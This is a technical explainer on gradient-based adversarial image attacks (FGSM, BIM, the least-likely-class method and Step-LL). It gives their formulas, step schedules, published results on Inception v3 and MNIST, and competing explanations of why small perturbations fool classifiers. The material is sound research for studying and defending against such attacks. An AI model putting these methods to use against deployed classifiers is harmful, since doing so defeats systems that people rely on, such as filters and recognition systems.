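# Fast gradient sign, basic iterative and least-likely-class adversarial images: how the methods work and how they compare

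## What are gradient-based adversarial images?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a computer program misclassifies it. In this report, the program is a neural network that names the main object in a photograph. A gradient-based method uses calculus to compute how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's error, then shifts the pixels accordingly. Researchers published the best-known gradient-based methods between 2014 and 2017. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in a single step. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps. The iterative least-likely-class method (ILLC) also takes many small steps, but towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.

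### Pixels, probabilities and the loss

A digital colour photograph is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, with three for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Researchers ran most comparisons of the three methods on Inception v3, a network from Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues' *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). The network takes pictures 299 pixels wide and 299 high, so each picture has 268,203 pixel values.

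From these values the network computes one score z for each class it knows, 1,000 in all. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k|X) = exp(z_k) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

Here X is the image and k is a class. The probabilities are positive and add up to one, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the network does on an image whose true class is y:

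J(X, y) = −log p(y|X)

If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero.

Training makes this number small. The network has adjustable parameters, or weights (just under 25 million in Inception v3), and the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to them, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker turns the same machinery on the image. The weights stay fixed at the values that training gave them, and the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, written ∇_X J(X, y). This gradient has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss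 rises as that value rises. For a small change δ to the image, the new loss is approximately

J(X + δ, y) ≈ J(X, y) + Σ_i δ_i · ∂J/∂X_i

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for this, works layer by layer from the output back to the input and computes all 268,203 entries of the gradient in one pass, so an attack that needs only one gradient takes very little computation. However, the approximation is reliable only close to the original image, and much of the difference between one-step and many-step methods comes from how quickly it loses accuracy farther away.

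Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the two uses of the gradient into one expression. With θ for the weights and E for the average over images, it reads:

min_θ E[ max_δ J(θ, X + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner part by finding the permitted change that makes the loss largest, and the defender solves the outer part by finding weights that keep even this largest loss small.

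### The perturbation budget

"Permitted" needs a definition, because an attacker with no limits could simply swap the photograph for a different one. The methods compared here use a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any single pixel value may change:

max_i |X′_i − X_i| ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the L∞ norm (or max norm) of the change. A budget of 8 lets all 268,203 values change at once, each by up to 8 steps in either direction on the scale of 0 to 255, about 3 per cent of the range.

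*Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) lists two main alternatives to L∞: L0, which counts the pixels that change, and L2, the Euclidean distance between the two images. If one attack shifts every value in an Inception v3 picture by 8 and another changes a single value from 0 to 255, the first change is about sixteen times larger by L2 (about 4,100 against 255) but much smaller by L∞ (8 against 255). Yuan and colleagues also describe an attack that minimises L0 by changing only one pixel. It fooled networks on about 71 per cent of the images in a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes.

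The argument for L∞ comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which also introduced FGSM. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits and so discard any detail finer than one step in 255. If every value in a picture changes by less than the precision of the sensor or the file, a classifier's answer should not change. That argument covers only very small budgets, and later experiments used much larger ones. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tried budgets from 2 to 128 and then kept to 16 or less, because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. This justification depends on human perception rather than sensor precision, and L∞ only roughly measures what people perceive. Mądry and colleagues, who use L∞ throughout, call better measures of perceived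 similarity an important direction for research.

Papers also use different units. Many scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, where a budget of 0.25 is equivalent to about 64 on the scale of 0 to 255.

### What the attacker knows and wants

All of these methods need the gradient, and computing it requires the network's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the weights of the network under attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has only partial information about the network's inner workings.

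A black-box attacker can still use gradients by computing them on a different network. The attacker trains or downloads this source network, computes adversarial images on it, and shows those images to the network under attack, called the receiving network here. (Most papers call it the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target class described below.) The attack works to the extent that the images transfer, meaning that a change computed to mislead one network also misleads another. Yuan and colleagues also describe a method in which the attacker sends the network under attack many slightly different images and estimates the gradient from its outputs. This method needs no source network but takes a great deal of computation. The transfer attacks in the comparison don't use such queries.

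Attacks also differ in aim. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) call an attack non-targeted (others write "untargeted") if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the network must output one particular wrong class, the target class. FGSM and BIM are untargeted and increase the loss on the true class. ILLC is targeted and reduces the loss on the target class. Yuan and colleagues observe that untargeted attacks are easier because they have many more ways to succeed. Although ILLC is targeted, Kurakin and colleagues scored it by whether the network stopped giving the true class, regardless of which wrong class it gave instead. All three methods therefore face the same test, but a high score for ILLC does not show how often the network gave the target class.

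Each of the three methods produces an image within the budget, but the network may still classify that image correctly. Kurakin and colleagues call every output an "adversarial image", whether or not it fools the network. A second paper from the same year, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), uses the more careful term "candidate adversarial image" and keeps "misclassified adversarial image" for images that the network gets wrong.

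### ImageNet, Inception v3 and two kinds of accuracy

Nearly all of the evidence that directly compares these methods comes from ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million labelled images. Its annual competition used a fixed subset with 1,000 classes. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that the photographs came from Flickr and other search engines and that people labelled each with one class. According to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the 2012 edition has 1.3 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test, whose labels the organisers held back. Experiments on adversarial images mostly use the validation images, which were not used to train the networks.

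The competition popularised two measures. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's most probable class is the true one. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the true class is among the five most probable. Top-5 accuracy makes sense for photographs that show several things but have a single label. It also separates mild errors from gross ones. Kurakin and colleagues call it uninteresting when an attack makes a network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Such an error lowers top-1 accuracy but may not change top-5 accuracy.

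Inception v3 has a top-1 accuracy of about 78 per cent and a top-5 accuracy of about 94 per cent on unaltered photographs. The exact figure varies slightly with the trained copy and the test procedure. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues reported 78.8 per cent top-1 in 2015, Kurakin and colleagues 78.4 per cent for the copy in their transfer study, and Tramèr and colleagues 78.0 per cent. The network therefore misclassifies nearly 11,000 of the 50,000 validation images without any attack. A plain count of wrong answers on adversarial images includes these errors, which some experiments exclude and others do not.

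### From a slow search to a fast step

People were disguising spam to get it past filters well before deep learning. Yuan and colleagues credit Battista Biggio and co-workers with publishing the first gradient-based attack, in 2013. It targeted simple classifiers and a neural network, and a person could easily spot the handwritten digits it altered.

In December 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), showed that deep networks fail on changes that people can hardly see. They looked for the smallest change r, by Euclidean length, that would make the network output a chosen wrong class l, with every pixel value still in its valid range. That problem is too hard to solve directly, so they solved an easier one, which Carlini and Wagner restate in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) as follows:

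minimise c · ‖r‖² + J(X + r, l)

The first term penalises large changes and the second penalises a low probability for class l. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too large, the change is too small to flip the label, while a c that is too small flips the label with a bigger change than necessary. The method therefore tries a series of values for c and runs a complete optimisation for each, so one adversarial image requires many gradient computations. The optimiser is box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose algorithm that uses a short record of past gradients to choose its steps and keeps the pixels within range (the "box").

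The search was slow, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used it to find a misclassified near-copy of every image they tried, on every network. In one demonstration AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065 on a scale of 0 to 1, or less than 2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

They also noticed that images made to fool one network can fool another, and that this depends heavily on the size of the change. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained a small network of the same design on each. The second network misclassified 5.9 per cent of digits altered just enough to fool the first every time, against 2.4 per cent of digits with random noise of about the same strength. When they increased the strength of the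 changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43 per cent, while random noise of strength 0.1 caused only 2.7 per cent errors. The two networks had no training images in common, so the weakness could not come from one particular training set.

Goodfellow and colleagues published FGSM a year later, in December 2014. They meant to train networks on adversarial images (adversarial training), which requires a fresh supply at every stage of training, and L-BFGS was too slow to provide it. L-BFGS searches for a change that produces a wrong label, so the size of the change varies from image to image. FGSM instead fixes the size of the change at ε, whether or not that is enough to produce a wrong label. In July 2016, Kurakin and colleagues introduced BIM and ILLC in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. Both methods keep ε as the limit on the change but use many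 gradients for each image. Kurakin and colleagues also tested all three methods on Inception v3 and then photographed printed copies of the images with a phone.

The transfer study, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, followed in November 2016. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial images on each of four Inception-family networks and tested them on the other three. They also used a one-step version of the least-likely-class attack (Step-LL) for adversarial training on ImageNet.

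Two papers in 2017 added randomness. In May, Tramèr and colleagues proposed a small random step before the single gradient step, because they had found that the gradient at the original image can be misleading. In June, Mądry and colleagues pointed out that repeated FGSM is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for constrained optimisation, and ran it from many random starting points within the budget. PGD is now the usual name for BIM with a random start. In October, Dong and colleagues added momentum, a running sum of the gradients from earlier steps that steadies the direction of each new step. They wanted images that would fool both the source network and receiving networks, and their method won the targeted and non-targeted attack contests at that year's NIPS machine learning conference.

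## How does the fast gradient sign method choose its perturbation?

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once. It then moves every pixel value by the full budget ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇_X J(X, y_true))

Here y_true is the true class, and the sign function turns a positive number into 1, a negative number into −1 and zero into 0. The method ignores the size of each gradient entry, so it moves a pixel value by ε whether that value has a strong effect on the loss or hardly any. This is the best possible step under an L∞ budget if the loss is linear.

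### Deriving the sign rule

The attacker wants the change δ that makes J(X + δ, y_true) as large as possible while every |δ_i| stays at or below ε. No formula gives the exact answer for a deep network, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear approximation of the loss around X. The attacker then only has to maximise the predicted rise, Σ_i g_i δ_i, where g_i is the gradient entry of pixel value i. The L∞ budget limits each pixel value separately, and moving one value leaves the others as much room as before. The attacker can therefore maximise each product g_i δ_i on its own. As δ_i runs from −ε to ε, the product follows a straight line, which is highest at one of its two ends. The best choice is δ_i = ε if g_i is positive and δ_i = −ε if g_i is negative, and in both cases the product equals ε|g_i|. Over all pixel values this gives:

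δ = ε · sign(g)

predicted rise in the loss = ε · Σ_i |g_i| = ε‖g‖₁

The sum of absolute values, ‖g‖₁, is the L1 norm of the gradient. Where g_i is zero, every permitted δ_i gives the same predicted loss. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derives FGSM as one case of a more general rule and sets sign(0) to 0, which leaves the corresponding input values unchanged.

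*Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) proves the same result for training. When the L∞ norm limits the size of a step, steepest descent moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each weight's gradient.

The sign step comes closer to the true maximum loss when the budget ε is small. According to *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), the loss after the step falls short of the maximum by an amount of order ε². For small budgets, halving ε therefore halves the gain but cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. This relationship isn't guaranteed for large budgets. A larger ε also makes misclassification more likely but makes the change easier for a person to see, according to *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), the manual for a widely used collection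 of attack software.

The formula that Papernot and colleagues give for FGSM leaves out the sign function, so as written it describes a different attack, which steps along the raw gradient.

### Steps for other budgets

A step along the gradient is the right answer to a different problem. Suppose the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change instead of the largest single change. The attacker then has to share out a fixed total, and the best step keeps the gradient's proportions:

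δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

predicted rise in the loss = ε‖g‖₂

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) records the name "Fast Gradient L2" for this variant. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) adds an L1 version, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. The best step under that limit puts the whole change on the one pixel value with the largest gradient entry. A lemma in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) covers all these cases. To first order, an attack with an Lp limit of ε can raise the loss by up to ε times the Lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

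For an image with only three pixel values, a gradient of (3, −1, 0.2) and ε = 1, the sign step is (1, −1, 1), and the predicted rise in the loss is 3 + 1 + 0.2 = 4.2. An L2 step of the same Euclidean length, about 1.73, is (1.64, −0.55, 0.11). Its predicted rise is larger, at 5.5, but it changes the first value by more than ε, which breaks the L∞ limit. Shrinking the step until it fits gives (1, −0.33, 0.07), and the predicted rise drops to 3.3 because the second and third values now change by less than ε.

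Experimental results are consistent with this arithmetic. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) cites tests by Agarwal and co-workers in which the signed gradient clearly beat the raw gradient in one-step L∞ attacks. The paper also notes that the raw gradient works well under L2.

### Why tiny changes add up

The L1 norm in the predicted rise sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries, one for each pixel value, so it can be large even when every entry is tiny. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 268,203 values in an Inception v3 input image, and each weight is either 0.0001 or −0.0001. With ε = 1, the smallest change an 8-bit image can hold, the sign perturbation moves each value by 1 in the direction that raises the score. Each move adds 0.0001, so the score rises by 268,203 × 0.0001, or about 26.8.

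If every value instead changes by 1 in a random direction, each contribution is equally likely to be 0.0001 or −0.0001, so most of them cancel. The average effect is zero, and the standard deviation is √268,203 × 0.0001, or about 0.05. The two perturbations are the same size by any of the norms above, but the first has more than 500 times the typical effect of the second. If the score is a wrong class's score z minus the true class's, a rise of 26.8 multiplies the odds of the wrong class against the true one by more than 400 billion.

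The size of the change in score depends on the number of inputs. On an MNIST digit, which has 28 × 28 = 784 values, the same weights and the same ε would move the score by only 0.08. In general, Goodfellow and colleagues write the change as εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight, so it grows with n even though ε stays fixed. They concluded that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is enough to cause adversarial examples.

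This contradicts an earlier guess by Szegedy, Zaremba and their co-workers, who suggested that adversarial images sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of images, much as rational numbers lie among the real numbers. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) attributes to them the view that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks creates these pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. For example, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for all others, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved one handwritten 4 steadily along its FGSM direction, a maxout network's ten class scores changed along nearly straight segments. The wrong answers persisted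 over a wide range of ε, whereas isolated pockets would have produced them only at scattered points.

### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues then tested FGSM on several kinds of classifier, mostly on MNIST.

| Classifier | Test images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
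| Shallow radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |

For comparison, a maxout network of this type got only 0.94 per cent of unaltered MNIST digits wrong.

The MNIST budget of 0.25, or about 64 on the 0 to 255 scale, is far coarser than the precision of any sensor. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that each MNIST pixel means either "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the altered digits. That defence does not apply to photographs. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 has no direct equivalent on the 0 to 255 scale, because preprocessing had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. It is about a fifth of that standard deviation.

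Logistic regression is the one case in the table where FGSM is exact. This classifier separates two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, with a single linear score w·X + b, and its loss is:

J = log(1 + exp(−y(w·X + b)))

The loss depends only on y(w·X + b) and rises as it falls. The change δ = −ε y sign(w) lowers that quantity by ε‖w‖₁, the most that any change within the budget can. This change raised the error rate on 3s and 7s from 1.6 per cent on clean digits to 99 per cent. With ten classes, the method is no longer guaranteed to find the most damaging change, even for a shallow softmax classifier, whose scores are all linear, because a single change cannot usually align with the weights of every class at once.

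The RBF network, by contrast, is far from linear because its units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern. It still misclassified more than half of the adversarial digits, but its confidence in those mistakes averaged 1.2 per cent, against 60.6 per cent on clean digits. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as support for their explanation, although they found that RBF units generalise poorly and could not train deep versions well.

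They also tested two rival ideas. An average of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1 per cent on adversarial images, although if the images exploited the quirks of individual networks, averaging should have removed those quirks. A classifier that had also learned to model the digits themselves had an error rate of 97.5 per cent. In another experiment, a maxout network trained on digits with a random ε added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2 per cent of FGSM images, because random noise almost never lines up with the weights.

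### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed this argument. They pointed out that the change in the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels, n, but so does the score itself, provided that weights and pixels keep the same distribution. The ratio between the two therefore stays constant. To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, added a little noise, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. Getting 99 per cent of the digits misclassified took a Euclidean change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Both equal a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so having about fifty times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

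They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial images. Every picture is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and give equal weight to every pixel on the right. If each of those 5,000 weights is 1, black pictures score 0, white ones score 5,000, and the boundary lies at 2,500. An FGSM step with ε = 0.25 moves the score by 1,250, which is a very large change by the εmn formula but only half the distance to the boundary. Crossing the boundary takes a change of 0.5 in every pixel on the right, which visibly turns the black half mid-grey.

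Tanay and Griffin proposed boundary tilting as an alternative to the linear explanation. Training images vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others. A classifier can tilt its boundary along a direction of little variation and still classify nearly all the images as before. The boundary then passes so close to the images that a small step in the right direction reaches it. In one calculation, where the variance was a million times smaller in one direction than in the other, tilting the boundary from 10 to 90 per cent of a right angle changed the label of only 0.2 per cent of the images. Their analysis and experiments concern linear classifiers, so they show that such tilting can happen, but not that it explains the behaviour of deep networks.

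The first objection depends on how closely the weights line up with the picture. In the example with 268,203 inputs, if every weight is positive and the average pixel value is 128, the clean score is about 3,400 and a shift of 26.8 is trivial. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, most of the terms cancel and the clean score is typically only about 7, positive or negative, so the same shift is almost four times as large. Enlarged digits resemble the first case, because neighbouring pixels repeat one another and the weights follow the broad shape of the digit.

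Networks at the start of training are closer to the second case. Designers give weights smaller starting values when a unit has more inputs, in proportion to 1/√n for n inputs, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the 2014 formula to account for this. The clean score then stays at about the same size, while the effect of the attack grows with √n instead of n, so quadrupling the number of pixels doubles the effect. They proved this for a wide class of networks before training. In their experiments the dependence persisted after training, although strong regularisation (penalties that keep the gradients small) weakened and eventually removed it.

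Another objection is that real networks may not be linear over the distance that FGSM covers. A ReLU network is exactly linear until some unit switches on or off, so a straight line through image space passes through a series of linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced an algorithm that finds every piece along such a line, and applied it to the line from an image to its misclassified FGSM version and to lines of equal length in random directions. The FGSM line crossed many pieces, whereas it would have stayed within one if the linear explanation held exactly. For normally trained networks, its density of pieces was a median of 1.36 times that of a random line, so these networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

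Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that the argument doesn't require exact linearity, since many linear pieces with nearly the same slope would suffice. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the rest of the line, and found an average error of more than 250 per cent. Networks trained to resist attack also had up to five times fewer linear pieces, whereas one would expect them to have more if excessive linearity made networks vulnerable.

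### What survives of the explanation

These measurements seem to clash with those of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who found that the first-order term predicts the damage from small attacks well and appears to dominate the higher-order terms. The two groups measured different things, however. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared whole gradients, with one entry for every pixel value, whereas the damage depends only on the slope along a single line. With s for the sign vector that FGSM computes at the original image, the exact change in the loss is:

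J(X + εs, y) − J(X, y) = ε ∫₀¹ s · ∇J(X + tεs, y) dt

The integral is the average slope of the loss along the line from the original image to the altered one. Individual gradient entries can change a lot along this line without changing the sign of that average. FGSM raises the loss whenever the average is positive, and the network misclassifies the altered image if the rise is large enough, even if the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the gradient farther along.

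*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) uses a similar idea in a proof. It shows that in fully connected networks with random weights, as at the start of training, one step along the raw gradient flips the answer with a probability that approaches one as the number of inputs grows. The proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, whereas earlier proofs of this kind required this in every direction around the input.

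A result for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, came later. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), Daniely and Mehalel proved that a single gradient step succeeds on random convolutional networks with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The step's Euclidean length need only be about 1/√n of the image's, up to a constant that depends on the network's design. The proof covers smooth activation functions but not ReLU. Both results concern untrained networks and the L2 step, so they support the mechanism but don't show what happens in a trained Inception v3.

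Other researchers have looked for the cause in the geometry of image space. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes and attacked a range of networks at each size. Adversarial images became easier to make as the resolution rose, the opposite of what Tanay and Griffin saw with their enlarged digits. This could be because the larger photographs contain real detail that interpolated digits lack, because the classifiers are deep networks instead of linear ones, or both. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

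Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the set of all images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90 per cent confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class extend in only about 20. A set that extends in so many dimensions passes close to every image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets resisted attack better. This is a correlation, and the supporting derivation covers only sets shaped like ellipsoids.

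Closeness to a wrong class explains why adversarial images exist, but not why one gradient is enough to find them. Montanari and Wu made this point about earlier geometric arguments. Approximate linearity still explains the success of a single gradient better. They also noted that approximate linearity is compatible with a rival account from 2019, in which networks rely on features that predict the class well but that a tiny change can alter.

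If the loss were exactly linear throughout the perturbation budget, the signs of its gradient would never change, and many small steps would produce the same image as one large step. In practice, however, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that repeated small steps do better.

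## How do the basic iterative and least-likely-class methods work?

Repeated small steps work better than one large step because the gradient changes as the image changes. The basic iterative method (BIM) changes each pixel value slightly, computes a new gradient at the altered image and repeats, so it can reverse a pixel's direction when moving it further would lower the loss. The iterative least-likely-class method (ILLC) uses the same loop to move the image towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability for the original image.

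### The basic iterative rule

Kurakin and colleagues defined BIM with a starting point and an update:

X_0 = X

X_{N+1} = Clip_{X,ε}{ X_N + α · sign(∇_X J(X_N, y_true)) }

X_0 is the clean image X, and each update turns X_N, the image after N steps, into X_{N+1}. The expression in braces is an FGSM step with a smaller step size, α, and a gradient computed at X_N instead of X. Clip then sets each pixel to the nearest value within ε of its value in the clean image and between 0 and 255. The true class y_true stays the same at every step.

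Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1, so each step changes a pixel value by 1. For the number of steps they used:

min(ε + 4, 1.25ε)

The number of steps is the smaller of 1.25ε and ε + 4, where ε is the budget. Up to ε = 16 this is 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. Above 16 it is ε + 4, which gives 36 steps at ε = 32 and 132 at ε = 128.

With α = 1, a pixel value needs at least ε steps to change by the maximum allowed amount, ε. The extra steps allow for changes of direction. Each step in the wrong direction uses up two of them, because another step has to undo it. At ε = 16 there are four extra steps, so a value can move in the wrong direction twice and still reach the maximum change.

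Kurakin and colleagues describe the number of steps as a heuristic, chosen to be large enough to reach the edge of the budget but small enough to keep the computation manageable. They did not claim that it makes the attack as strong as possible. In their transfer study, they note that iterative methods typically do more harm with more steps, so the original results may understate what BIM can do within a given budget.

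Taking the sign also keeps the step from shrinking when the gradient is small. If the network gives the true class a probability very close to one, the cross-entropy loss is almost flat, and a step proportional to the raw gradient would barely change the image. A sign step still changes every value by α, unless its gradient entry is exactly zero. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on the 2017 NIPS contests, gives this as the reason BIM makes rapid progress.

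### A two-pixel example

Take an image with only two pixel values, and let u and v be their offsets from the clean image. Suppose the loss rises by:

J = u + v − 0.4v²

The loss rises steadily with u. Its slope in v is 1 − 0.8v, so it rises with v until v = 1.25 and then falls. With a budget of 4, the method takes five steps of size 1.

At the clean image both slopes are 1, so FGSM moves both values up by 4 and lands on (4, 4). The linear approximation predicts a rise of 8. The actual rise is 4 + 4 − 6.4 = 1.6, because v has gone far past its best value. BIM takes a different route:

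| Step | Slope in v before the step | Offsets after the step | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | (2, 2) | 2.4 |
| 3 | −0.6 | (3, 1) | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | (4, 2) | 4.4 |
| 5 | −0.6 | (5, 1), clipped to (4, 1) | 4.6 |

After one step, BIM matches FGSM's final result with a quarter of the change. At (2, 2) the slope in v is negative, so BIM moves v back down while u keeps rising. The last step takes u to 5, and clipping returns it to 4.

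A shorter FGSM step would not have closed the gap, because J peaks at only 2.5 along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (4, 4), at the point (2.5, 2.5). The two pixel values need changes of different sizes, but a single sign step always changes both by the same amount.

The best point within the budget is (4, 1.25), where J = 4.625. BIM misses it because steps of size 1 jump over v = 1.25. A sixth step would take the image back to (4, 2), where J is only 4.4, and BIM would then alternate between that point and the fifth-step point forever. With α = 0.25, BIM would reach the best point exactly, but u would take 16 steps to reach 4, which is more than three times the computation to increase J by 0.025.

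### Moving towards the least likely class

MNIST and CIFAR-10 have few, clearly distinct classes, so Kurakin and colleagues considered it enough to push an image away from its true class without choosing a new one. On ImageNet, which has many closely related classes, BIM may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another.

The softmax function explains why BIM favours such mistakes. With z_k for the score of class k, the gradient that BIM follows is:

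∇_X J(X, y_true) = Σ_k p(k|X) · (∇_X z_k − ∇_X z_true)

Each term in the sum is the direction that raises the score of class k relative to the true class, weighted by the network's current probability for class k. The term for the true class is zero. Suppose the network gives the correct breed a probability of 0.90, a similar breed 0.09, and all other classes a total of 0.01. The similar breed then has nine-tenths of the weight on wrong classes. Unless the gradients for other classes are much larger, BIM moves the image towards that breed, and the breed's weight grows as its probability rises.

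Later measurements are consistent with this. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) collected 289,244 adversarial images that fooled a network other than the one used to make them. About 71 per cent were classified into one of the five classes that ranked highest for the clean photograph. Of the images made from canines, 84.6 per cent were classified as another canine class. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so a wrong class picked at random would be a canine about 13 per cent of the time. This evidence about BIM is indirect, because the study looked at transferred images and allowed the iterative attack a budget of 38.

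ILLC avoids near misses by choosing a distant class in advance. It takes the class with the lowest probability on the clean image:

y_LL = arg min_y p(y|X)

It then runs the BIM loop with a different label and a minus sign:

X_0 = X

X_{N+1} = Clip_{X,ε}{ X_N − α · sign(∇_X J(X_N, y_LL)) }

The step size and number of steps are the same as for BIM. The target class stays fixed, even when its probability rises and another class becomes the least likely. For a well-trained network, the least likely class is usually very different from the true one. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of a dog mistaken for an aeroplane.

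The minus sign in the update follows from two changes of sign. BIM lowers the probability of a class, whereas ILLC raises one, so the step along the gradient of log p changes from minus to plus. The loss is J = −log p, which reverses the sign again in both methods:

BIM: −∇_X log p(y_true|X) = +∇_X J(X, y_true)

ILLC: +∇_X log p(y_LL|X) = −∇_X J(X, y_LL)

ILLC has to change both the label and the sign used in BIM. Adding the gradient of J(X, y_LL) would push the image away from a class to which the network already gives almost no probability, and subtracting the gradient of J(X, y_true) would make the network more confident in the correct class. Yuan and colleagues describe ILLC as an attempt to maximise the cross-entropy loss, but their formula has the minus sign and therefore reduces the loss on the target class.

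Written out in class scores, the ILLC direction is:

−∇_X J(X, y_LL) = Σ_k p(k|X) · (∇_X z_LL − ∇_X z_k)

While the network still assigns a high probability to the true class, the term for that class has nearly all the weight. The early steps therefore raise the score of the least likely class relative to that of the true class. As a result, ILLC can make the network misclassify an image even if the network never assigns it to the target class.

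ILLC doesn't need the true class, because its target comes from the network's output on the clean image. Choosing the target also requires no extra gradient computation, because the first one already runs the clean image through the network and produces all 1,000 probabilities.

Other attacks choose their targets differently. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner use a random wrong class for the average case. For the best and worst cases, they attack every wrong class and keep the easiest or the hardest, though on ImageNet they sampled 100 classes to save time. Choosing the least likely class is a quick way to guess a hard target, but it isn't guaranteed to be the hardest. In the competition report, Kurakin and colleagues call the method that allows any target the Iterative Target Class Method and say that it almost always reaches its target if it runs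 for enough steps.

### Four methods and their cost

The attacker makes two separate choices: whether to take one step or many, and whether to move away from the true class or towards the least likely one. In the transfer study, Kurakin and colleagues give the rule for Step-LL, the combination that their first paper had left out:

X_adv = X − ε · sign(∇_X J(X, y_LL))

Step-LL is to ILLC what FGSM is to BIM.

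| | One step of size ε | Many steps of size α, with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the true class | FGSM | BIM |
| Towards the least likely class | Step-LL | ILLC |

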